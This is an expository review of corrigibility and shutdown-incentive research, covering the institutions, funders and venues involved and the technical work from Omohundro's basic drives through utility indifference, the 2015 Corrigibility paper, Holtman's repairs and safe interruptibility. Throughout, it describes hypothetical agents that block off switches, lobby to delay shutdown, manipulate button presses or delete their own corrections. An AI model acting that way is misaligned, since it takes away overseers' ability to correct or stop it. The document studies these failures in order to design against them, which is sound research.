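# Where the corrigibility and shutdown-incentive papers were published, and who wrote them

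## The problem, the institutions and the kinds of publication

An artificial agent is corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct, change or shut it down. Since 2008 a small number of computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers have tried to define corrigibility exactly and to design agents that have it. Much of the work came from a nonprofit in California, an institute at Oxford, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The work borrows most of its models from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, but one claim is that mainstream researchers in that field hardly ever cited it or built on it. Whether that is true depends partly on where the papers appeared and who counts as mainstream.

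The problem can arise even in a simple machine. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might earn one point for each room it cleans, at one room a round, with a battery that lasts ten rounds. Its off switch is on the charging dock in the hall. After the third room, there is an even chance that the owner notices wet paint on the robot's wheels and switches it off, after which it earns nothing more. If the robot leaves the dock alone, it can expect 3 + ½ × 7 = 6.5 points. If it spends the first round pushing a laundry basket in front of the dock, it can clean nine rooms and earn 9 points. A program that picks the highest-scoring plan therefore blocks the switch, even though nobody programmed it to fear being switched off.

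Rewarding the robot for shutdown creates the opposite problem. Suppose the owner adds 20 points whenever someone presses the switch. If nobody has pressed it by the last round, the robot can earn 1 point by cleaning one more room, or 20 by provoking the owner into pressing the switch, perhaps by knocking over a vase.

The technical use of "corrigible" comes from a paper that three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper: "Corrigibility"*, calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent has default incentives to resist. When MIRI announced a later paper in 2016, it gave a stronger definition, in which a corrigible agent recognises that it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators maintain,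 improve or replace it. A robot that leaves the dock uncovered and stops when the owner presses the switch meets the first definition, but the second seems to require more, perhaps that the robot report the paint on its wheels.

The shutdown problem is the narrower problem of designing a useful agent that shuts down when people tell it to and does not try to control whether they give that instruction. The definition specifies a useful agent because a robot that never moves is easy to switch off. "Corrigibility" (2015) turned these intuitions into a list of requirements and found no design that met them all.

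### Rewards, policies and learning

In reinforcement learning a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, which rooms are clean, whether a basket blocks the dock), a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected value of

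r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The discount factor can reverse the robot's choice. At γ = 0.9, blocking the dock is worth about 5.5 points and leaving it alone about 4.6. At γ = 0.5, blocking it is worth about 1.0 and leaving it alone about 1.9, because the room the robot could clean now is worth more than everything that comes later. For the same reason, some later theorems on shutdown concern only patient agents, those with γ close to 1.

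An on-policy algorithm estimates the value of the policy the agent is actually following, including any outside interference. An off-policy algorithm estimates the value of one policy, usually the best available, while the agent follows another. The standard examples are Sarsa (on-policy) and Q-learning (off-policy). Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and both move that estimate towards a target after every step. Sarsa's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next. Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′, ·), where max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

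In the paper that MIRI announced in 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible", meaning that it does not learn from interruptions to avoid or seek them, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The paper builds on a difference between the two learning algorithms. Suppose the owner takes the controls whenever the robot enters the kitchen and steers it out. Under Sarsa, the forced moves lower the estimated value of entering the kitchen, and the robot can learn to keep away from places where people interfere. Q-learning's target leaves the forced moves out.

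### Four institutions

Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's chief executive, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption, and MIRI turned to the risks around 2003. From 2013 its main subject was "agent foundations", the theory of idealised agents, and the corrigibility paper dates from those years. In the 2024 update, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on, though he dates the shift itself to 2023.

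MIRI's money has come mostly from a few large donors. The largest named donor in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, as updated in April 2026, is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gave $15.9 million. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave almost as much, $15.6 million, in a single gift, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). A lack of money does not explain why MIRI cut back its technical work. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports a further $10 million from Moskovitz and reserves that had roughly tripled, yet MIRI (2025) describes its remaining in-house alignment research as "a small amount". Because the group that named the problem has largely moved on to other work, a shortage of recent follow-up papers would not by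 itself show that outsiders had ignored the problem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, in 2005 to study what its website calls "big-picture questions for human civilization". Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011. The Oxford Martin School supplied 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016. Open Philanthropy then became the most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and acknowledges that his account is not unbiased. The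 university, in a statement that a commenter quotes under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, referred to a "difficult decision" and to the institute's important contribution.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, says it aims to turn AI research in general towards "provably beneficial systems". Open Philanthropy provided the founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years, on the reasoning that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, 2016). By June 2022 its grants to CHAI had passed $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. CHAI is still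 active and planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

Google employs DeepMind's safety researchers and funds their work. Orseau was already publishing on interruption at DeepMind in 2016. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the present AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the company's main group "working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI systems". Two years earlier, a team member answering a question under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* estimated its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundary. Most of the projects that Shah and Farquhar list concern language models, including work on monitoring the models' written reasoning, but one strand, causal alignment, still deals with the general theory of agents.

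These four groups are connected through shared funders and people. Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of MIRI, FHI and CHAI, and the Future of Life Institute, a smaller nonprofit, gave money to MIRI and to researchers at FHI and CHAI. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators, later became director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while still a Berkeley professor. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote the team's earlier summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). MIRI introduced Armstrong as one of its research associates in 2016, and FHI's website lists the interruptibility paper among FHI's key publications. A citation from one of these groups to another is therefore weak evidence that an idea has spread.

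### What each kind of publication signifies

A technical report is a paper that an institution publishes itself. It may have had careful readers, but no outside editor could have rejected it. Oxford's catalogue entry for the final report of the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) lists the institute as publisher and the peer-review status as "Reviewed (other)", which gives little information about the review. A preprint on a public server has a similar standing.

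Workshops are one- or two-day meetings on a special topic, usually attached to a large conference. Reviewers read the submissions lightly, and the organisers generally want to bring together people who share an interest. The first corrigibility paper came out as a report, and the AI & Ethics workshop at AAAI 2015 then accepted it. Citing it only as "AAAI 2015" makes acceptance look harder than it was.

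The main track is the fully reviewed programme of a conference. Typically three or more experts assess each paper, often without knowing who wrote it, and the largest conferences accept about a quarter of submissions or fewer. In most of computer science, a main-track paper ranks at least as high as a journal article, and machine-learning researchers tend to read conference papers first. Philosophers' reputations and jobs depend instead on journal articles, which may go through months of revision.

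| Venue | What it is | Standing and readers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine-learning conference, since 1987 | Among the top two or three in its field; reinforcement-learning researchers publish and read here |
| AAAI and IJCAI | General AI conferences, since 1980 and 1969 | Selective; readers from every branch of AI |
| UAI | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, since 1985 | Smaller but well respected, strong in probability and decision theory |
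| TMLR | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal, since 2022 | Reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would care, more than whether the result is important |
| AIES | Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, since 2018 | Full review; a mixed audience of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists |
| AGI | Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, since 2008 | Reviewed but small; little read by mainstream machine-learning groups |

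The AGI conference had a local connection for some of the authors. Sandberg notes that its 2012 meeting took place in Oxford, in parallel with FHI's own conference on AI. A paper there reached people who already took the topic seriously. FHI researchers later began to publish regularly at AI conferences, partly, Sandberg says, because AI practitioners were sceptical "that there was any real science to AI safety". Publishing on a main track was partly a way for the researchers to answer that doubt.

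LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum have no gatekeeper, and readers vote and comment after publication. Much of the argument about corrigibility has taken place there. One commenter on Bourgon's update asked how publishing on LessWrong fitted with the need to convince a wider audience. Another replied that academic publishing is 10 to 100 times slower than placing a piece in the media. A third objected that the judges of a blog post often lack the expertise to tell truth from convincing nonsense, and that speed is a poor excuse for an organisation that has held its views for decades. The objection about speed is a strong one for the formal work, since a theorem about utility functions does not become outdated in a year. But small or half-formed points may never suit a journal, a point also made in the same thread. Researchers who follow only conferences and journals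 would miss much of the discussion, so their failure to cite it need not mean that they had read and dismissed it.

### Sorting the groups

Below, a group counts as safety-motivated if it says it does the work because of risk from advanced AI, or if it has funding for that reason. A mainstream reinforcement-learning group publishes on reinforcement learning mainly for other reasons and has no institutional tie, such as a grant or a joint appointment, to a safety-motivated organisation. Some authors, including most philosophers, fit neither category. An extension is a paper that proves, builds or tests something new using an earlier paper's formalism; only citing the earlier paper is not enough.

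Pieter Abbeel is hard to classify. He is a Berkeley professor known mainly for reinforcement learning and robotics, and by that record he is a mainstream researcher. He also co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game" (2016) with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Open Philanthropy's grant page names him among CHAI's founding investigators and collaborators, along with Satinder Singh Baveja of Michigan, another prominent reinforcement-learning researcher. The paper therefore counts as safety-motivated under the definition. But if researchers no longer count as mainstream once they join a safety centre, the claim of neglect becomes easier to confirm, because the count excludes the people most likely to bring the ideas into mainstream research. It is better to treat Abbeel's co-authorship as a partial counterexample and report it by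 name beside any count.

Orseau is hard to classify because of his employer, DeepMind. It made its name in reinforcement learning, and most of its researchers have aims other than safety. The classification here depends on the purpose of the team and the paper, regardless of employer. The interruptibility paper has a safety purpose and a co-author from FHI and MIRI, so it counts as safety-motivated even though a commercial laboratory supported half of it. A paper by DeepMind's game-playing researchers, with no safety researcher as a co-author, would count as mainstream even though they work for the same company as a safety team.

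## 2008–2015: Utility indifference and the first corrigibility paper

The formal work on shutdown starts from an informal argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, where Omohundro (2008) reasoned that a capable machine with almost any goal will try to stay switched on, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. It can't play chess once it is off, so by its own standard almost any action that keeps it running is better than letting somebody unplug it. The robot will also guard its utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, because a later version with a different utility function would play less chess, which the present robot rates poorly.

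The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference. Omohundro had ten minutes to present it, at a workshop after the main meeting in Memphis. It contains no theorem about shutdown. Omohundro borrows a result from economics, that agents whose choices are inconsistent can lose resources for nothing, and argues that self-improving machines will therefore come to act consistently to maximise some utility function. Whether such a machine resists shutdown depends on how far ahead it plans. The robot vacuum cleaner with a discount factor of 0.5, for example, left the dock alone. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, describing the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and the papers that followed looked for a way to counteract them. The argument met a hostile reception. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls audience members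 standing up at lectures, red in the face and screaming.

### Making a machine indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would take control of the explosives or the guard before it did anything suspicious, so the detonator gives less protection than it seems to. Armstrong wanted to remove the AI's reason to take control of them. Giving destruction the same utility as successful rebellion would do this, but the designers would have to know the utility of rebellion, and if they knew that, they could simply set it to zero.

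Armstrong's solution needs no such knowledge. Between the detonator and the explosives sits a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, which nearly always lets the signal through (X = 1) and very rarely blocks it (X = 0). The designers sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within each group, they leave the utility u alone in the worlds where the signal fails. In the worlds where it gets through, they replace u with

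u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds in the group with X = 1, and U(E₀) is the average for those with X = 0. The two averages are now equal. Armstrong proved that an agent with the new utility function does not care, before X happens, how likely the signal is to get through. It plans as if the explosives will never go off, although all its beliefs are true.

The same method can replace one goal with another. Armstrong gives the formula in a short forum note, *Indifference utility functions*. The agent has utility u as long as nobody presses a button, or if someone presses it and the change fails. If the change goes through, the agent has utility v + C, where

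C = E(u | press, change fails) − E(v | press, change succeeds)

and E(u | …) is the value the agent expects from u under the stated condition.

Suppose the button switches a robot vacuum cleaner from cleaning (u) to waiting on its dock (v), and the robot expects 10 points from cleaning and 1 from waiting. Without compensation, it loses 9 points when the button is pressed, so it would give up anything less than 9 points to prevent a press it saw coming. With compensation of C = 10 − 1 = 9, it gets 1 + 9 = 10 points after a press, the same as if it had kept cleaning. It then gains nothing by blocking the button or provoking the owner into pressing it, and if blocking takes any cleaning time, the robot does better to leave the button alone. However, C must change when the robot's expected score from cleaning changes. If a fresh battery raises that score to 14, a fixed C of 9 leaves a gap of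 4 points, and the robot again has an incentive to block the button.

Armstrong's five-page paper, published by the Future of Humanity Institute as Technical Report 2010-1, grew out of a forum post where readers raised objections. One pointed out that an AI which ignores the explosives would still try to avoid every other countermeasure, so it might behave well only until it was strong enough to survive them all. Armstrong conceded that the gain might be small. Another reader described an agent that is indifferent to dying, buys a lottery ticket and arranges to die if it loses. It then survives only in worlds where it has won, so the compensation for dying seems to be worth as much as the jackpot. Armstrong replied that the formula compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the detonator fires, the ticket has lost in all of them, so the compensation is the value of having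 lost. The reader accepted this.

Two weaknesses remained. If the AI works out in advance that the signal cannot fail, the formula divides zero by zero, so Armstrong preferred a quantum event to a coin toss. An AI that rewrites its own code might also drop the adjustment. Armstrong thought the AI would normally have no reason to do this, but he could not prove it.

### Five requirements and no design that meets them

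Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set the problem out as a list of requirements, which they call desiderata. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Armstrong of FHI. MIRI released it in October 2014, ahead of the AAAI-15 workshop on AI and Ethics in January. Their agent has a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards it for shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into one function U such that:

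1. the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. it has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. it has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press;
4. it builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise it maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The model involves no learning, and the paper reports no experiments.

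The simplest candidate for U pays U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed sum c for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will pay to prevent a press if c is too low, and will pay to bring one about if c is too high. For instance, suppose normal operation is worth 10, the chance of a press is one half, and for 1 point of U_N the agent can move that chance down to 10% or up to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

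| Payment for shutdown (c) | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press unlikely | Pay to make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | **8.2** | 1.8 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Only the middle row gives the right behaviour, because there c equals what the agent could have earned by carrying on. In a more complex world, nobody knows that figure in advance, and it changes whenever the agent has good or bad luck.

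The second candidate is therefore a version of Armstrong's indifference. After a press the agent receives U_S plus a correction

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

that makes the two cases equal for every first action. This gets a good deal right. The agent does shut down after a press, because f does not depend on a₂ and so cannot affect the last choice. It will also not give up any U_N, however little, merely to change the probability of a press. Before the button comes into play, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it.

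That certainty also makes the design fail the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and a version that obeys the stop button scores 1 point lower on U_N than one that ignores it. If the machines keep running after the button is pressed, U_S falls by 1,000. But f subtracts the agent's expected U_S, so the loss cancels out, the 1-point gain remains, and the agent leaves out the stop command. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss.

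The design also rewards the agent for "managing the news", a phrase Soares and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 points of U_N for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails as well. So it builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. By the same logic, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads, which breaks the second. They also describe a worse case, in which an agent that cannot reach its own button commits itself to doing damage after bad luck so that people will press it.

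This is the same lottery trick as in 2010. It works here because the 2015 correction compares a press with no press, which lets the agent collect the value of a coin toss that it has lost. Armstrong's C instead compares a press that succeeds with a press that fails. With the arm in place, the coin has landed tails in both cases, so the compensated value is 0 and the arm is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5, no more than watching. Soares and colleagues suspected that the 2015 correction's failure "may be fixable" with counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened) in place of conditional probability. They thought the problem with the fourth requirement was more fundamental, because that requirement conflicts with the fifth: an agent that maximises U_N exactly cannot devote any resources to keeping other machines stoppable.

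"Corrigibility" gives reasons to doubt quicker remedies. If the programmers penalized deception, the agent would look for forms of deception that the penalties did not cover. Making the agent uncertain about its utility function would not help if the programmers made a mistake in how it resolves that uncertainty. For example, if they told it to find out what gives people inner satisfaction, it might settle on drugs and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out.

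*Corrigibility in AI systems*, a MIRI grant proposal that builds on the paper, is more hopeful about uncertainty. In it, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI asked for $200,000 over two years, most of it for a postdoctoral researcher. They planned to extend the shutdown problem to environments that the agent can only partly observe. They also wanted to find out whether an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility function, without knowing that function, would treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence of its own error. The off-switch game of 2016 develops that idea.

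Armstrong also had his own paper at the workshop, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), about an agent that learns its values from people and may try to influence what they teach it. In his example, the agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good and that killing is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it judges the results by its present, divided values, it does not ask. Asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, because the answer "cake" would commit it to the less productive option. Armstrong derived a condition that would remove this motive, but he did not know how to build an agent that meets it, so he used indifference instead. A correction like C makes the agent a pure u-maximiser before the change of values and a pure v-maximiser after it.

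The two workshop papers differ slightly on the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version avoids the failure with the construction machinery, but that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Armstrong is less confident. He concedes in a footnote that the agent might neglect the mechanism for updating its values, or build other agents without one, and says only that a small tweak may resolve this.

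### Repairs

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) gathered five indifference methods in the preprint *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and restated them in a form closer to reinforcement learning. Xavier O'Rourke was at the Australian National University, but the preprint also lists FHI as an affiliation for O'Rourke and MIRI as a second one for Armstrong, so the work stayed within the same small group.

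Their example is a robot at a concert hall. At the door it is supposed to give wristbands to guests who seem old enough to drink, and later, at the bar, it earns a point for every drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of the guests, and the robot loses a point for each mistake the human finds. The robot gives everybody a wristband because it can expect 0.99 points a guest that way, compared with about 0.5 if it gives them only to guests who look like adults.

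One remedy is to make the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every identity card. The robot cannot influence the answer to that question. Another is to treat the move from door to bar as a change of reward function, from R to R′, and to pay the robot a correction at that moment:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

Here h is everything the robot has done and observed so far, V* is the most it could still expect to earn under R, and V is what it will actually earn under R′. The second term cancels whatever the robot stood to gain from the extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that such an agent pursues R as well as possible until the change and R′ as well as possible afterwards. Both terms start from the actual history h, so a coin that has landed tails stays tails and the agent has no reason to manage the news.

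The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of the world and that the change comes at a set time. The design is also fragile, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction C from its own code. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest shrinking the second term very slightly, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep C. They present indifference as a step towards corrigibility in its stronger sense, which includes active help. The corrigibility transformation of 2025 is a later attempt to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction.

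The most detailed fix came from outside these institutions. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect in Eindhoven, pays for the research himself. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), another preprint, he claims to meet all five requirements. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 points for each petrol car. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth round. The agent can build nine cars in a round instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. In Holtman's simulations, an agent without his correction lobbies for delay whenever it can, and with enough influence it delays the press for the whole life of the factory.

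Holtman's correction is the value of the current state to an agent that keeps the old reward function, minus its value to an agent with the new one. The agent calculates both values when the button is pressed. At every level of lobbying power that Holtman compared, an agent with this correction builds petrol cars for six rounds, accepts the button press and switches to electric cars.

Holtman ran the 2015 correction in the same factory. The simulated agent can predict the press with certainty, so "no press" has probability zero and the expectation that depends on it is undefined. This is the division by zero that Armstrong had warned about. Holtman had to substitute a zero for the undefined value to run the simulation. The resulting lobbying is therefore weak evidence about the design, except that it shows the design breaks down when a press is certain. The test with the coin and the arm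 is more informative. The agent could bet a round's production, double or nothing, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. Holtman's agent declined at 40% and was indifferent at 50%, as it should be for a fair bet.

Holtman's agent still builds the arm when the odds are good and building it takes no resources, which Holtman counts as a breach of the third requirement. To remedy this, engineers must physically design the system so that the agent would need a lot of resources to press or disable the button. One suggestion is a control centre that keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, so that people can "press the button" by no longer sending it.

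The claim about the fourth requirement is the weakest. An extra penalty stops the agent from building a second car line that nobody can halt, but not from building such a line for engines alone, because the new reward function counts only finished cars. Holtman assumes that capable agents will usually prefer helpers they can stop, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but Soares and colleagues wanted a design to guarantee this behaviour.

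Holtman also adds a sixth requirement, that the agent look after the equipment it will need once someone has pressed the button. Without this requirement, the simulated agent would not give up a single car to keep its ability to build electric cars later.

Unlike the earlier models, Holtman's places the reward function inside the world, where the agent and others can alter it. The proofs hold only in worlds where the agent always has a best action that leaves the function intact. In one of Holtman's examples, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring, which no agent can survive with its corrigibility intact. In another, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars to delete the correction, and six cars are enough. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raises the number needed to about 5,000, but a penalty that large also makes the agent easier to blackmail.

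Holtman put the idea more simply in two later papers. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent whose goals people can change repeatedly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent with a second, deliberately false model of the world. The agent works out the best action in that imaginary world, then performs it in the real one. If the stop button has no effect in the imaginary world, the agent has no reason to interfere with the real button.

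In forum comments written after these papers, Holtman argues that the lasting contribution of the 2015 paper is its list of requirements, and that its own design failed because it used a conditional probability where it needed a counterfactual. By Holtman's account, Armstrong and O'Rourke had a correct design for a particular case, and the 2016 paper on safe interruptibility has a correct and more general one but does not connect it to the 2015 requirements. Holtman says the 2020 paper has such a design and makes that connection. Holtman considers the technical problem "mostly solved" and points out that MIRI never proved it impossible. Holtman's own work is part of the field being judged, and Holtman grants that the answer depends on what one means by "corrigibility" and "solved". The gap in the fourth requirement is a good reason not to call the problem solved.

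These repairs attracted little attention, and someone on the forum called the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result". Holtman partly blames the paper's dense mathematics. The second version, from April 2020, had already switched to the notation of Markov decision processes to reach more readers.

Holtman's comments also suggest one reason mainstream researchers might have had no use for any of this. Most model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of its world and plans with it, already produces agents that are corrigible in roughly the sense of the 2021 paper. If that is right, a mainstream group could build such agents without needing to cite the theory. But Holtman made the point in a comment, and had not yet written the paper that would argue it in full.

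## 2016: Safe interruptibility at a machine-learning conference

The agents in the 2015 papers resisted or sought shutdown because they could foresee it. An agent that learns by trial and error can learn similar behavior without foresight, because interruptions change the rewards it learns from. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, its owner has to shut it down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it receives no reward. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, the average reward for the outdoor job is now 0.5, which is less than for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, which its owner didn't intend.

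The forum note *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an obvious remedy, deleting the interrupted episodes from the agent's experience, backfires. Before discounting, action a is worth 1/3 and action b is worth 1/2. Action a sometimes leads to a poor state where people always interrupt the agent. If the designers delete the interrupted episodes, only those that avoided this state remain, and a seems to be worth 2/3. The agent then chooses a, even though it is worth less and leads to more interruptions.

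### Interruption as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations and rewards alone and temporarily override its actions. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function I(h), between 0 and 1, which determines from the history h of actions and observations whether to interrupt the agent, for instance because it is on the edge of a cliff or because an operator has sent a signal;
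- an interruption policy π_INT, which the agent follows during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away;
- a bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, which limits the probability of interruption at step t.

If the agent's own policy is π, the probability that it takes action a is

θₜI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) · π(a | h)

For example, if I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy the other 10%.

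I and θ give the probability that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability that somebody presses it, so they are part of the agent rather than its environment. The shutdowns in the rain therefore look like the robot's own decisions to stop, rather than a fact about outdoor work that a good learner should take into account. Carrying a box still earns a reward of 1, and some learning algorithms can learn this even if the robot often stops halfway. The scheme resembles a standard device in reinforcement learning, the "options" of Sutton, Precup and Singh, which are policies that an agent follows for a while before it chooses again.

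The bound θ is there so that the agent can explore. If interruption always succeeded in some state, the agent could never learn what its own choices there would lead to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and approach it over time. This means the agent must sometimes ignore the button, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an emergency stop. In their proofs, it keeps doing so, but less and less often.

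### What counts as safe

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy, after any number of interruptions, tends towards the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To state this exactly, let hₜ be the history up to step t, interruptions included. Let V*(hₜ) be the most that any policy could expect to earn from then on without interruptions, and let V^π(hₜ) be what the agent's own policy π would earn under the same condition. Then π is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θₜ that tends to 1 such that, with probability 1,

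V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

In the weak sense, only the average of this gap over time has to tend to 0, so the agent may still blunder occasionally. Because both values start from the same history, the definition does not count rewards the agent has already lost to interruptions or damage it can no longer undo.

While the paper was under review, Armstrong (2016) described interruptibility as "safe policy change" and corrigibility as "safe value change" in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*. Utility indifference was an attempt at corrigibility in this sense, since it compensates an agent for a change in its goals. The warehouse robot is an example of interruptibility because its goals stay the same throughout.

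### An agent that avoids interruption

An agent that maximizes its reward while accounting for interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a also gives 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take action b, which gives no reward.

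| Behaviour, starting in state 1 | Discounted rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always a, without interruptions | 1 + ½ + ¼ + … | 2 |
| Always a, with an interruption in state 2 half the time | 1 + ½ × ½ + at most (¼ + ⅛ + …) | at most 1.75 |
| Always b | 0.9 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) | 1.8 |

An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses b. It never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it. It keeps earning 1.8 indefinitely, although it could earn 2 from state 1 without interruptions. The more frequent the interruptions, the less attractive a becomes. The bound in the second row is 2 − θ/2, which falls below 1.8 when θ exceeds 0.4.

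Safe interruptibility therefore lowers the agent's reward. The safe agent keeps choosing a and earns at most 1.75, when it could have earned 1.8. This loss makes sense if the interruptions are part of training or supervision, not the job. In its press release, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gives the example of a Mars rover training on Earth. Engineers shut it down and put it back whenever it strays out of bounds, which nobody will do on Mars. Another example is a delivery vehicle that should not learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

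### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The policy that would be best without interruptions is safely interruptible by definition, so designers could train an agent first and add the button afterwards. The harder case is an agent that people interrupt while it is still learning. Whether that agent becomes safely interruptible depends on which of the two standard algorithms it uses, because their targets differ.

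To estimate the value of a in state 1, Q-learning adds the immediate reward to half the value of the best action in state 2. That action is a, even if an interruption has just forced the agent to take b. The estimate therefore tends to 2, and the agent keeps going to state 2. Sarsa instead uses half the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which is often the forced b. Its estimates converge to the value of the interrupted policy, so the agent ends up preferring b in state 1.

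Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term. Their variant, Safe-Sarsa, computes the target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the agent take a different one. The estimates then no longer depend on θ.

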